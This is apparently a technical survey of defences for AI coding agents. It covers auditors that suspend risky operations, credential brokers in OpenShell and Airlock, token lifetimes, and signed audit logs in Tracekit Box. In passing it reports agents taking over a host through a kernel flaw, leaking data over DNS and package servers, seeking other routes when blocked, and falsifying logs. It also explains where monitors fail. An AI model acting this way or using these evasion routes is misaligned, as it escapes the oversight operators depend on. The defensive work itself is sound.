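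Two of the attacks that AgentSentinel missed with Claude ran in processes at the fifth level, one level deeper than the limit. A higher limit would have covered them but would have required more queries.

Every scenario contained an attack, so the tests don't measure how often false alarms would occur in normal use. All four models are now old, but newer ones still need a defence. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) selected 50 desktop tasks on which Claude 4.5 Opus had acted unsafely in every run. A safety instruction in the system prompt only reduced its rate of unsafe behaviour to 50%.

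The paper doesn't report the delay in seconds, because network delays made the timings unreliable. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rules settled 56% of the suspended operations and earlier approvals settled 14%. The rest went to the language model, which made an average of 2.8 queries for each tool call.

### A repeat with a newer model

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) retested AgentSentinel and reported weaker results. Joos and Pradel were comparing it with their own system, also called AgentBouncer, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their 340 attacks combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, such as a malicious tool or a poisoned repository. Both the agent and the auditors used GPT-5.6 Luna.

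| | No defence | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took effect | 99.41% | 33.82% | 10.59% |
| Harmless tool calls that the defence caused to fail | – | 2.48% | 0.25% |
| Ordinary coding tasks solved | 71.47% | 76.47% | 72.94% |
| Time for an ordinary task | 60 seconds | about 274 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Model queries for an ordinary task | – | 63.7 | 7.8 |

Joos and Pradel also dispute that AgentSentinel pauses operations in time. In 24 attacks, it killed the process after the full damage had occurred. In one of these, the auditor correctly identified the deletion of a system file, but the file was already gone. Another 37 attacks had a partial effect before AgentSentinel killed the process.

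A possible explanation is that suspending a process is different from holding its system call. If AgentSentinel suspends a process with a signal, Linux normally acts on the signal only when the process leaves the kernel, and by then a quick call such as a deletion has finished.

AgentBouncer holds the call itself, using the same seccomp notifications as Sandlock. If it refuses the call, it returns a permission error, and the program can often continue. For example, `ls` still lists files when it can't look up their owners' names. The race that the Linux manual warns about applies here too, unless AgentBouncer takes the same precautions as Sandlock.

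Late kills explain only part of the difference. About 115 attacks succeeded against AgentSentinel, so stopping those 24 in time would still have left 27% of all attacks successful. AgentSentinel's auditor had no access to web addresses or request contents, and it approved the connection to the attacker in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer's proxy decrypts this traffic, and its auditor approved the connection in only two.

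The agent in this repeat used only a shell, so the claim that AgentSentinel protects agents that operate a screen still rests on the original 60 scenarios.

### When suspension is worth the delay

The delay comes almost entirely from the language model. AgentBouncer's queries took 3.3 seconds each on average. At that speed, AgentSentinel's 63.7 queries would take 210 seconds, close to the 214 that Joos and Pradel measured. A process would use up its 110 seconds after about 33 such queries. By contrast, *ActPlane* (2026) enforces written rules in the kernel and reports an overhead of 1.9% to 8.4%.

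Rules alone can be too strict, however. When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and refused everything that its 60 fixed rules did not allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its ordinary tasks. This was a harsh test, because the rules did not let the agent write to the project folder, which any normal sandbox would allow. With the model in place, rules and stored decisions settled all but eight of about 28,000 requests per task, which is a better way to divide the work between rules and model than AgentSentinel's.

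Suspending operations also makes false alarms less disruptive. In 85 ordinary tasks, AgentSentinel wrongly blocked 36 tool calls, but the agent tried again and solved as many tasks as before. If the auditor had sent alerts instead, 10,000 tasks would have produced about 4,200 false alerts, which staff would need 350 hours to check at five minutes each. Asking the user to approve each operation would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed.

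A mistaken alert does not interrupt the task. Alerts suit operations that someone can undo, such as edits to files with a backup. Suspending the agent for several seconds is justified before an irreversible operation, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending data to a new address or granting access to an account. Even AgentSentinel's delay may be acceptable when the agent works in the background, but a person watching the screen would probably switch AgentSentinel off.

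The operator also has to keep checking the auditor. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that AgentSentinel decides on individual operations but collects no evidence of whether its auditor remains adequate over time. AgentSentinel's success rate ranged from 61.7% to 96.7% depending on the model, so a routine model update could weaken the defence without any visible fault. Running a few harmless tasks and known attacks after each update would reveal such a decline.

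## OpenShell: credentials held outside the sandbox, and what a short lifetime adds

OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents that NVIDIA launched in March 2026, runs each agent in a sandbox and, like Nono, keeps the real keys in a trusted process outside it. This process, which security engineers call a broker, adds the keys to approved requests. Because no program in the sandbox can reach the keys, a monitor does not have to catch one reading them.

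Another remedy is to give the agent a short-lived credential. Expiry and a broker protect against different things, and many companies will need both.

### Four properties of a credential

"Short-lived" describes only one of the four properties that determine how much harm a credential can do.

| Property | What it limits | What an attacker can do if nothing else is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | How long a stolen copy works | Anything the account permits, until the credential expires |
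| Permissions | Which actions the service accepts | Those actions, for as long as the credential lasts |
| Tie to one task | Who can use the credential | Misuse it from inside that task |
| Custody | Whether the agent ever holds it | Send harmful requests through the broker |

A credential can be short-lived without being kept outside the sandbox. Cowork's token, for example, lasts for a single session but is inside the virtual machine with the agent. The reverse is also possible, as when a broker holds a permanent GitHub key so that the agent never does.

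Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Including the task's name ties a token to the task only loosely, because investigators can tell whose token it was but a thief can still use it. A service can tie the token more tightly and prevent that use by also requiring the sender to prove possession of a matching private key. The credential that OpenAI shared across its workloads was not tied to any task.

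### How a program gets a short-lived credential

A program that has to prove its identity with a password still holds a permanent credential. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, avoids this. In SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, a service on each machine accepts a local connection and uses the kernel to identify the process at the other end. It compares details such as the process's user account and container with a list the operator registered. If they match, the process receives a signed identity document with a name such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/task-4812`.

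The kernel can identify a container, but it can't detect whether the agent inside is following planted text. Two tasks running under one account in the same container also usually get the same identity, so this method works best when each task has its own sandbox.

The program then exchanges its identity document for a token that a particular service accepts. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines such an exchange for OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons. The program sends its existing token and specifies the service and permissions it needs. The issuer decides what to grant and returns a new token, normally with its lifetime in seconds. A request can also include both a person's and a program's identity, so that the new token records that the program is acting for the person.

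Unless the log distinguishes an agent from its user, it attributes the agent's actions to the user. IBM's Agent Identity, which integrates with OpenShell, can record the person as the subject and the agent as the actor, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Vault, a secrets store from IBM's subsidiary HashiCorp, can issue short-lived credentials.

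When the program uses the token, the service checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the permissions and whether the token is meant for this service. Many services do this without contacting the issuer, which is fast but means the issuer can't cancel a token before it expires.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets a program exchange an identity token for temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with one hour as the default. The program requests a role, which is a set of permissions, and can include a policy that can only narrow those permissions. AWS checks the role's permissions again whenever the credentials are used, so an administrator can cut off stolen credentials before they expire by adding a rule that refuses any issued before a given time.

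### What a stolen token is worth

A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime has half that lifetime left on average. That is 6 hours for a 12-hour token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute one, the two limits AWS sets.

Whether the thief can finish before the token expires matters more than the average time remaining. If the theft takes time t, shorter than the token's lifetime L, the chance that enough time remains is 1 − t/L.

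| Time the thief needs | Chance with a 12-hour token | Chance with a 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.998% | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 98.6% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 0% |

A short lifetime works well against theft that takes time, such as a stranger finding the token in a log the next day. It also means nobody has to cancel 10,000 leftover tokens after tasks finish. It does almost nothing against a script that sends the token out within milliseconds.

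Assuming that the theft happens at a random moment also overstates how much a short token lifetime helps. If a poisoned repository triggers the theft as soon as the task begins, the token is new and the thief can use it for nearly the full 15 minutes.

Expiry doesn't stop a thief who can renew the token. Some issuers also provide a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to request new tokens, and a thief who copies both can keep renewing. A hijacked agent doesn't need a copy, because the issuer renews tokens for whichever process can prove the task's identity, and the agent runs in that process's sandbox. Its access lasts until the task ends or someone intervenes, whether each token lasts 15 minutes or 12 hours. A thief who holds the signing key, as OpenAI's agents did, can also choose the token's permissions.

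How much a short lifetime adds depends on how fast the operator can revoke access. If the operator always revokes a stolen token at time R after the theft, and R is shorter than the token's lifetime L, the thief can use it for R − R²/(2L) on average. If staff took the full 30 minutes of OpenAI's new rule to revoke the token, a thief could use a 12-hour token for about 29 minutes on average. A 15-minute token would expire before staff revoked it, giving the thief 7.5 minutes on average.

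Fast revocation can remove the difference between the two tokens, but only once someone or something notices the theft. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a ServiceNow integration lets companies revoke an agent's access within seconds. If revocation took ten seconds, a thief could use either token for about ten seconds after the theft was noticed. Expiry limits the thief's access even if nobody notices the theft.

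### One request through OpenShell

Take an agent whose task is to summarise the open issues in a company's GitHub repository. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe OpenShell's components before they modify them, and NVIDIA describes the checks on each request. Together they give this sequence:

1. The developer creates the sandbox through the gateway, the server that manages many OpenShell sandboxes. The developer attaches a GitHub token and a policy that permits reading from GitHub.
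2. The gateway starts a supervisor for this sandbox and passes it the policy and the token. OpenShell puts the supervisor and the sandbox in separate environments, such as two containers. It also sets up an outer network fence, which blocks every connection from the sandbox except the channel to its supervisor.
3. A small helper process inside the sandbox starts the agent. It limits the agent's file access with Landlock and uses a seccomp filter to trap its network calls.
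4. The agent runs a command that requests the list of issues, with a worthless stand-in where the token belongs. The helper traps the connection and passes it to the supervisor.
5. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and checks whether this request may use the token. It then replaces the stand-in with the real token, contacts GitHub itself and relays the reply.

OpenShell's developers call the helper inside the sandbox the "broker", but the supervisor is the broker in the usual sense. The helper holds no credentials, and the supervisor treats it as untrusted.

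If the agent now tries to post a comment on an issue, the supervisor can block the request, because its web traffic rules can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. As with Sandlock's proxy, checking encrypted traffic this way requires a certificate that the programs in the sandbox trust.

OpenShell's helper traps the system call that any program has to make, so OpenShell doesn't depend on programs obeying proxy settings, as the first Windows sandbox for Codex did. The fence still applies to any program that gets past the helper.

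OpenShell routes calls to the model separately. NVIDIA states that it removes any credential the agent has supplied and adds the real one before forwarding the call. The theft through Cowork used the attacker's own key, so this would have blocked it, as long as the policy also blocked direct connections to Anthropic's service.

### Earlier versions, and NVIDIA's own test

In May 2026, the supervisor still ran inside every sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. It received credentials from the gateway and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that became administrator of its own container could presumably have read the supervisor's memory. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox.

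NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) claims that agent code never receives the real keys, but also that the agent receives its credentials as environment variables. Both can be true only if the variables contain placeholders. Operators can check their own version of OpenShell by reading the variable inside a test sandbox and comparing it with the real key.

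During a long task, an agent may need access that nobody foresaw, which creates pressure to loosen the rules. OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a maximum that the operator has set. If they don't, it can identify a specific action that exceeds the maximum.

NVIDIA tested this arrangement with agents that tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. Biometric Update reports that OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect and that no agent wrote to the repository.

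The single mistake is the most useful part of the result, because it shows why a fixed check should follow an AI reviewer. The rest is weak evidence, because the sessions lasted nine hours in total, NVIDIA ran them itself, and the agents had one target. Even with no successes in twelve sessions, the true success rate could be as high as about 22% per session.

### What Airlock changes

OpenShell's standard setup can put the supervisor in a container on the same machine as the sandbox, so both share the host's kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take the credentials the supervisor holds, switch off the supervisor's policy and alter its logs. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a host machine through a kernel flaw.

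Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's gateway and supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, which use a feature of Arm processors to protect their memory even from the host's operating system. The researchers assume that the agent controls its own kernel and that the host may be helping it.

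The agent's virtual machine has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine serves both. It has no usable network card or disk of its own. Airlock's supervisor checks every outside connection against the policy before opening it, and treats anything from the agent's machine as potentially forged. The supervisor also makes the connection to that machine itself and accepts none from it, so a hijacked agent has no open port on the supervisor to attack.

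OpenShell enforces file rules with Landlock inside the sandbox, where they fail if the agent takes over the kernel. Airlock also enforces the same rules from outside and applies them to every process in the agent's machine, including the helper.

The last addition is a log that survives a successful attack on Airlock. The Airlock machine sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. Records of file access are sent every two seconds. An attacker who took over the Airlock machine would get the credentials, but could therefore hide only the last few seconds of file operations, name lookups and unencrypted requests.

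### What Airlock's tests measured

The tests compared the speed of ordinary OpenShell, running in one confidential virtual machine, with that of Airlock, which uses two. There were twelve tasks, each repeated six times. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Average per task | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Airlock with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
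| Time for local commands, files and the harness | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | – |

Local work took a third longer, but the user's total wait would grow by only 7%, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger delayed each new connection by about a quarter of a second, and an average task opened nearly 15 of them. Large transfers slowed down the most, with data moving between the two machines at less than half the speed of the ordinary setup. A task that downloads many gigabytes would therefore slow down more than these tasks did.

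These numbers are approximate because no processor with the required Arm feature was on sale. The researchers used a small development board that imitates the feature in software, and they expect real hardware to be faster.

Nobody tried to break out of Airlock in these tests, so the evidence for its security is its design. The design improves security by removing the shared kernel as a way to reach the supervisor. However, the trusted side still contains a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines and the code that reads the agent's requests. An agent that finds a flaw in that code can attack it through the two permitted devices. Abdollahi and colleagues also concede that an agent could still pass information to a malicious host through timing.

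### What an agent can do with a credential it cannot read

A broker stops an agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still use it through the broker. If the policy lets an agent comment on GitHub issues, a hijacked agent can paste the company's source code into a public comment. The supervisor would add the real token because the policy allows the request. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees.

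Holding credentials outside the sandbox therefore cannot replace narrow permissions. It does limit misuse to actions that the broker allows, and the misuse ends when the operator stops the task, because the stand-in credential doesn't work anywhere else. All requests also pass through the broker, where the operator can record or limit them. For example, the broker could allow ten comments an hour, which would not affect a normal task but would slow down a theft.

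A credential can also leak back into the sandbox. Some services repeat parts of a request in their reply, for instance in an error message, and those parts may include the real token. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest tying tokens to a private key, so that a stolen token is of little use without the key. A broker could also search each reply for its own secrets before relaying it.

### One broker per task or a common one

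A shared broker is the simplest arrangement because the operator has only one program to patch and one place to store keys. But it is also the most valuable target in the system, and every task is connected to it, as was the case with OpenAI's package server.

The calculation for shared containers also applies to a shared broker. If 10,000 tasks use the same broker and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking it over, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds and exposes the credentials of all the others.

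Each OpenShell sandbox has its own supervisor, but the supervisors get their credentials from a gateway that many sandboxes share. NVIDIA's *Manage Gateways* states that the gateway stores these credentials. An attacker has to go through a supervisor to reach the gateway, which should be difficult, but the result is sensitive to how difficult it is. The table uses a guess that one in 100 captured supervisors leads to the gateway.

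| Arrangement | Expected number of tasks with exposed credentials |
|---|---|
| One common broker | about 6,320 |
| A broker for each task and no common store | 1 |
| A broker for each task and a common gateway | about 100 |

Even at one in 100, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the gateway, so the operator should work on securing it before hardening supervisors further. A basic step is to require a login. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that gateways have refused to start without authentication since version 0.1.6, released on October 27, 2026. Giving each team its own gateway would limit the loss from any one of them.

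Short lifetimes help most when an intruder breaks into the gateway. If the gateway stores permanent keys, an intruder who copies its database can use them until they are all replaced. If it instead requests a 15-minute token when a task needs one, any copied tokens expire within 15 minutes. The gateway still needs authority to request tokens, and an intruder who stays inside can use that authority to get new ones. The operator can keep the signing key in a hardware module that signs tokens but never releases the key, so that the intruder can't get new tokens once the operator shuts the gateway down.

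Airlock gives every agent its own gateway as well as its own supervisor, which uses more memory. The Airlock machine had 1 GB in the tests, which may be more than it needs. At that size, running the 100 coding tasks from the earlier microVM budget would add 100 GB to the roughly 410 GB already in use and nearly fill a 512 GB server.

### What short lifetimes and brokers cost to run

Issuing the tokens takes little compute. If 10,000 long-running tasks each renew a 15-minute token halfway through its life, the issuer handles 22 requests a second, compared with about one every two seconds for 12-hour tokens. An ordinary server can sign far more than 22 tokens a second. The eight-minute tasks in the microVM budget would not need to renew their tokens.

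The issuer's reliability is a bigger concern. If it fails, tasks using 15-minute tokens renewed at the halfway point would start losing access after 7.5 minutes, and all of them would lose it within 15. With 12-hour tokens, staff would have six hours to repair the issuer before any task lost access. One-hour tokens renewed after 30 minutes may be a reasonable compromise for a company without engineers on call.

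Long tasks can also fail when a token expires partway through. For example, a program that reads its token only once, at the start, may fail near the end of a multi-part upload. An agent whose request is refused may look for another credential, much as OpenAI's agents looked for other routes. A broker avoids most of this because it can add a fresh token to each request without interrupting the agent. In October, OpenShell added the ability to suspend a sandbox. Any token inside a sandbox suspended overnight will have expired by morning, but the supervisor can likewise fetch a new one.

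Some services accept only permanent keys. The operator can keep such a key with the broker, replace it regularly, and use the broker's policy to set the permissions and time limit that the service lacks. NVIDIA's attached credentials follow this pattern. Operators cannot add new ones to a running sandbox, and OpenShell removes them when the sandbox is deleted.

Replacing a stand-in with the real key works only if the program sends the key in its requests. AWS's own tools use the secret key to sign each request and never send the key, so the broker has to do the signing. For services like this, Anthropic suggests a tool that runs outside the sandbox, accepts a few commands from the agent and makes the authenticated requests. This also avoids decrypting traffic, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

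That kind of work is probably the largest burden. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) describes both the price and the management effort of NVIDIA's full architecture as substantial. A small team can start by putting the one or two credentials that would do the most damage behind a proxy and giving the agent narrow, expiring tokens for everything else.

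## Tracekit Box: a signed record of what left the sandbox

A broker can record every request that uses a credential. Tracekit Box, the open-source tool that gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM, extends this idea to everything that leaves the sandbox. The microVM has no network card. Connections, secrets and file changes have to pass checkpoints on the host, where a separate program called the signer decides what to allow and signs a record of it. Ghosh, of Cygnux Labs, which develops the tool, described it in an October 2026 preprint.

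### What an audit record must show

Suppose a company claims that its agent changed only the files it was allowed to change. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Each record must then contain enough detail to apply that rule:

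| What the record must show | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The task, and who requested it | Task 4812, for the developer who started it | Nobody can trace the action to an agent |
| The action and its details | Write this exact content to `login.py` | Approval of one change can pass for approval of another |
| The decision and the outcome | Allowed, then written | A refused request looks like a completed one |
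| The policy and its version | File rules, version 3 | Nobody can check the decision against the rules then in force |

Zhao criticises a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, because it requires a field for the action but not for details such as an email's recipient.

Tracing an action to its origin is harder when agents delegate work. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. The paper proposes that the user's software, every agent and every service keep separate records with a shared identifier, so that an auditor can find where the request changed.

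The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Why an agent's own log proves little

The harness, the software that runs an agent, normally writes the log of its own run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

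They then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The researchers made aider falsify its log as it ran, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after aider wrote it.

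Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a research harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other.

The remedy is a second record that the harness cannot write to. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the harness, covering its exchanges with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then checked each record against the other. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Language models given only the harness's log did worse in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs as altered.

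Zhao explains that in an audit, one unauthorised action can disprove a company's claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the record. In one of Zhao's invented examples, the signature on a log of an agent's emails is valid, but the log lists three emails and the mail server's log shows four. Tracekit Box tries to provide evidence that its record is complete by closing every exit from the sandbox that would leave no record.

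### A checkpoint at every exit

The microVM can communicate only with Box's program on the host. It has no connection to the signer, which is another process on that host.

| What passes the checkpoint | What Box records | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A command started from the host | The full command, its folder and its settings | The signer, before the command starts |
| A network connection | The host and port | The signer, before Box connects |
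| Use of a secret | The secret's name and the host, never its value | Box, by a fixed rule |
| A request to the model | The host, path, status and size | The signer, for the connection only |
| A file change | The path and a hash of the new content | The signer, for each file |

As in OpenShell, the agent holds only a stand-in for each secret. Box inserts the real value if the request goes to the right host and the stand-in is in the right place. The signer then signs a record of the use.

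If the agent requests a host that is not on the allowlist, and the signer does not object, Box holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides. Box does not look up the host's name before that decision, because the lookup itself could carry data to whoever runs the domain's name server. The microVM cannot look up names at all, which closes the DNS route that an OpenAI agent used in September.

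Box fails closed. Unless the operator deliberately turns recording off, it does not start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, it refuses all further requests. If it cannot save an important record, such as a use of a secret, it stops the microVM and records the gap.

### One file change, from the agent to the host's disk

Suppose a developer asks an agent in Tracekit Box to fix a failing login test.

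1. Before the microVM starts, Box copies the project onto a read-only disk. It leaves out Git's own data and files that usually contain credentials, such as `.env` files.
2. The agent edits `login.py`. The microVM saves the change on a second disk that started empty. The signer is not involved yet, and the developer's own copy stays as it was.
3. When the job stops, a helper in the microVM turns the contents of the second disk into a patch, a text file that lists the changes. Box saves the patch on the host.
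4. The developer can read the patch and then tells Box to apply it. Box refuses the patch if Git would interpret it differently. It builds the new files in a temporary location, with the developer's Git settings switched off so that the patch cannot trigger any program they name.
5. Box asks the signer about each file, and gives it the path, a hash of the new content, and whether the change deletes the file or turns it into a link.
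6. If the signer allows every file, Box checks that the developer's copy has not changed in the meantime. It then writes the files and records which ones it wrote.

The hash ties the signer's approval to the exact content that reaches the disk. If the signer refuses any file, Box writes none of the files. However, if a disk error interrupts the writing, Box reports which files it has already changed but does not restore them.

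Planted text could also have made the agent edit a file in `.github/workflows`, which controls what GitHub runs after the next upload. Box refuses such changes unless the developer has explicitly permitted changes to sensitive files. The `.env.old` file in Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario would have survived too, because Box would not have copied it into the microVM.

### How an outsider verifies the record

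The signer uses a private key to sign each record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any character of the record has changed. A hash chain links the records of each job.

The signer also builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of all its records. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, is left. It then signs the root. An outsider can confirm that a record belongs to the tree without seeing the other records. The tree in Ghosh's demonstration had 5,978 records, so the proof for any one of them needs at most 13 other hashes.

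When the job ends, the operator exports the job's records in one file and the public keys in another. The outsider runs a verification program, which needs no network connection. It checks the signatures on the records and the root, checks the hash chain, and confirms that the job's first and last records are in the tree.

This proves only that nobody changed the records after the signer signed them. A dishonest operator could invent a whole history, sign it with a new key and supply the matching public key. The outsider should therefore get the public keys separately, preferably before there is anything to dispute. Who could forge a record also depends on where the signer runs:

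| Where the signer runs | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| Under the same account as Box | Any program on the host that runs under that account |
| Under its own account on the same host | An administrator, or whoever controls that account |
| Under its own account, with a witness on another machine | The same people, but the witness would expose later rewriting |
| Inside an automated GitHub job | The job itself |

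Once a witness countersigns the root, the operator cannot replace old records unnoticed. The countersignature does not show whether a record was true when it was signed. All the records Ghosh has published come from signers under the same account as Box, which is one of the weaker arrangements.

The signatures also cannot prove that the job ran in a microVM without a network card. If the agent had another way to connect to the outside, its records would still verify. The evidence that the records include every connection comes from the microVM's design, and an outsider has to trust that the operator used that design.

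Records held by other companies can reduce this dependence on the operator. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls exactly matched the record kept outside the harness, and the operator could not have edited the provider's copies.

### Tests so far

Ghosh reports that 13 end-to-end checks on a server with hardware virtualisation all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the image download and start-up. One check confirmed that the microVM had no network card, and another confirmed that Box blocked a secret's placeholder when it appeared in the wrong part of a request.

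Ghosh also sent large numbers of malformed inputs to the code that reads data from the microVM and from outside servers. This exposed nine faults, which Ghosh has since fixed. The most serious could have delivered a real secret to the wrong site while the record named only the permitted host. The record's signature would still have been valid, because the signer signs whatever Box reports.

These tests were scripted, and Ghosh acknowledges that no study has yet had a capable agent try to escape the sandbox. Ghosh says the code went through three rounds of independent review before the release but doesn't name the reviewers. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of Tracekit Box. The evidence so far shows that the checkpoints work in ordinary cases, but gives little indication of how they would withstand a determined attack.

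The demonstration produced 102 records, including 46 decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer's default rules allowed all 39 connections but flagged them as suspicious, even though many were ordinary package downloads. These flags are as unhelpful to a reviewer as Falco's alerts were in King and colleagues' tests.

### What a signed record leaves out

Activity that stays inside the microVM leaves no record. If the operator starts a coding agent with one command, the signer decides on that command but not on the hundreds of commands the agent then runs. An agent could attack the microVM's kernel for an hour without adding an entry to the record. Detecting that requires a sensor inside the microVM, such as Falco.

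For a model request, Box records the size and status but not the text the model wrote, so it could not expose an invented reply like those in Dai and colleagues' tests.

A record of a permitted request does not show what the request was for. For most encrypted connections, Box can read only the host, the port and the server's name, so a download and an upload produce the same entry. The theft through Cowork would have produced a valid record of an allowed connection.

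The record also shows only the first destination of outgoing data. Ghosh warns that the public package server for the Go programming language fetches packages from whatever site a request names. An agent can hide data in that name, and the server will pass it on. OpenAI's package server relayed requests in a similar way. Ghosh offers only one remedy, a shorter allowlist.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The receipt would add evidence that Box lacks about the request's content. The scheme works only with services that adopt it, and a dishonest service could sign a false receipt or misuse the data afterwards.

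When a person approves a connection, the record shows that someone with access to the host approved it. Zhao notes that no such record can show what the person understood.

### The cost of keeping records

Ghosh has not measured how much the signer slows a job. In one check, the signer refused a command and the whole exchange took about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, the demonstration's 46 decisions would take about half a second. A signer on another machine would add a network delay, as Airlock's ledger did.

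The delay also depends on how safely the system stores each record before letting the action continue. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a logging system in which this level of safety can be set for each request, and notes that fast tamper-evident logging is still an active research problem.

Box's records should need little storage. If 10,000 tasks each produced as many records as the demonstration, the operator would have about a million to keep. At the rate in King and colleagues' study, system-call logs for as many tasks would contain 35 million events. Keeping the model's full conversations takes more space. In Dai and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, the outside record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the harness's own logs. In the form the researchers stored it, it took up 2.78 times as much.

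Failing closed has drawbacks too. If the signer fails, every microVM on that host loses its connections, although Box limits each host to eight microVMs by default. If Box's program crashes, the developer can no longer apply the changes or export the record from any job that was running. Connections that need approval fail if nobody responds within two minutes, so an overnight job needs a complete allowlist or someone on call.

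The records may also contain private data. Box removes registered secrets, but a command can include a customer's name or an unregistered password. Box also records, in readable form, up to 4 kilobytes of text that the operator passes to a command. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of the draft that Zhao criticises, advises services to log an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token itself. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict, and limiting who can read them and for how long.

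Hash chains make private data harder to remove, because deleting a name from an old entry looks the same as tampering. The operator can avoid this by signing only a hash of the sensitive text and storing the text elsewhere, where it can be deleted without breaking the chain. Someone could still work out a name or email address from an ordinary hash by trying likely values, so the hash should also depend on a secret value. Box does this for some of the records it exports, including the task description, but not for the commands.
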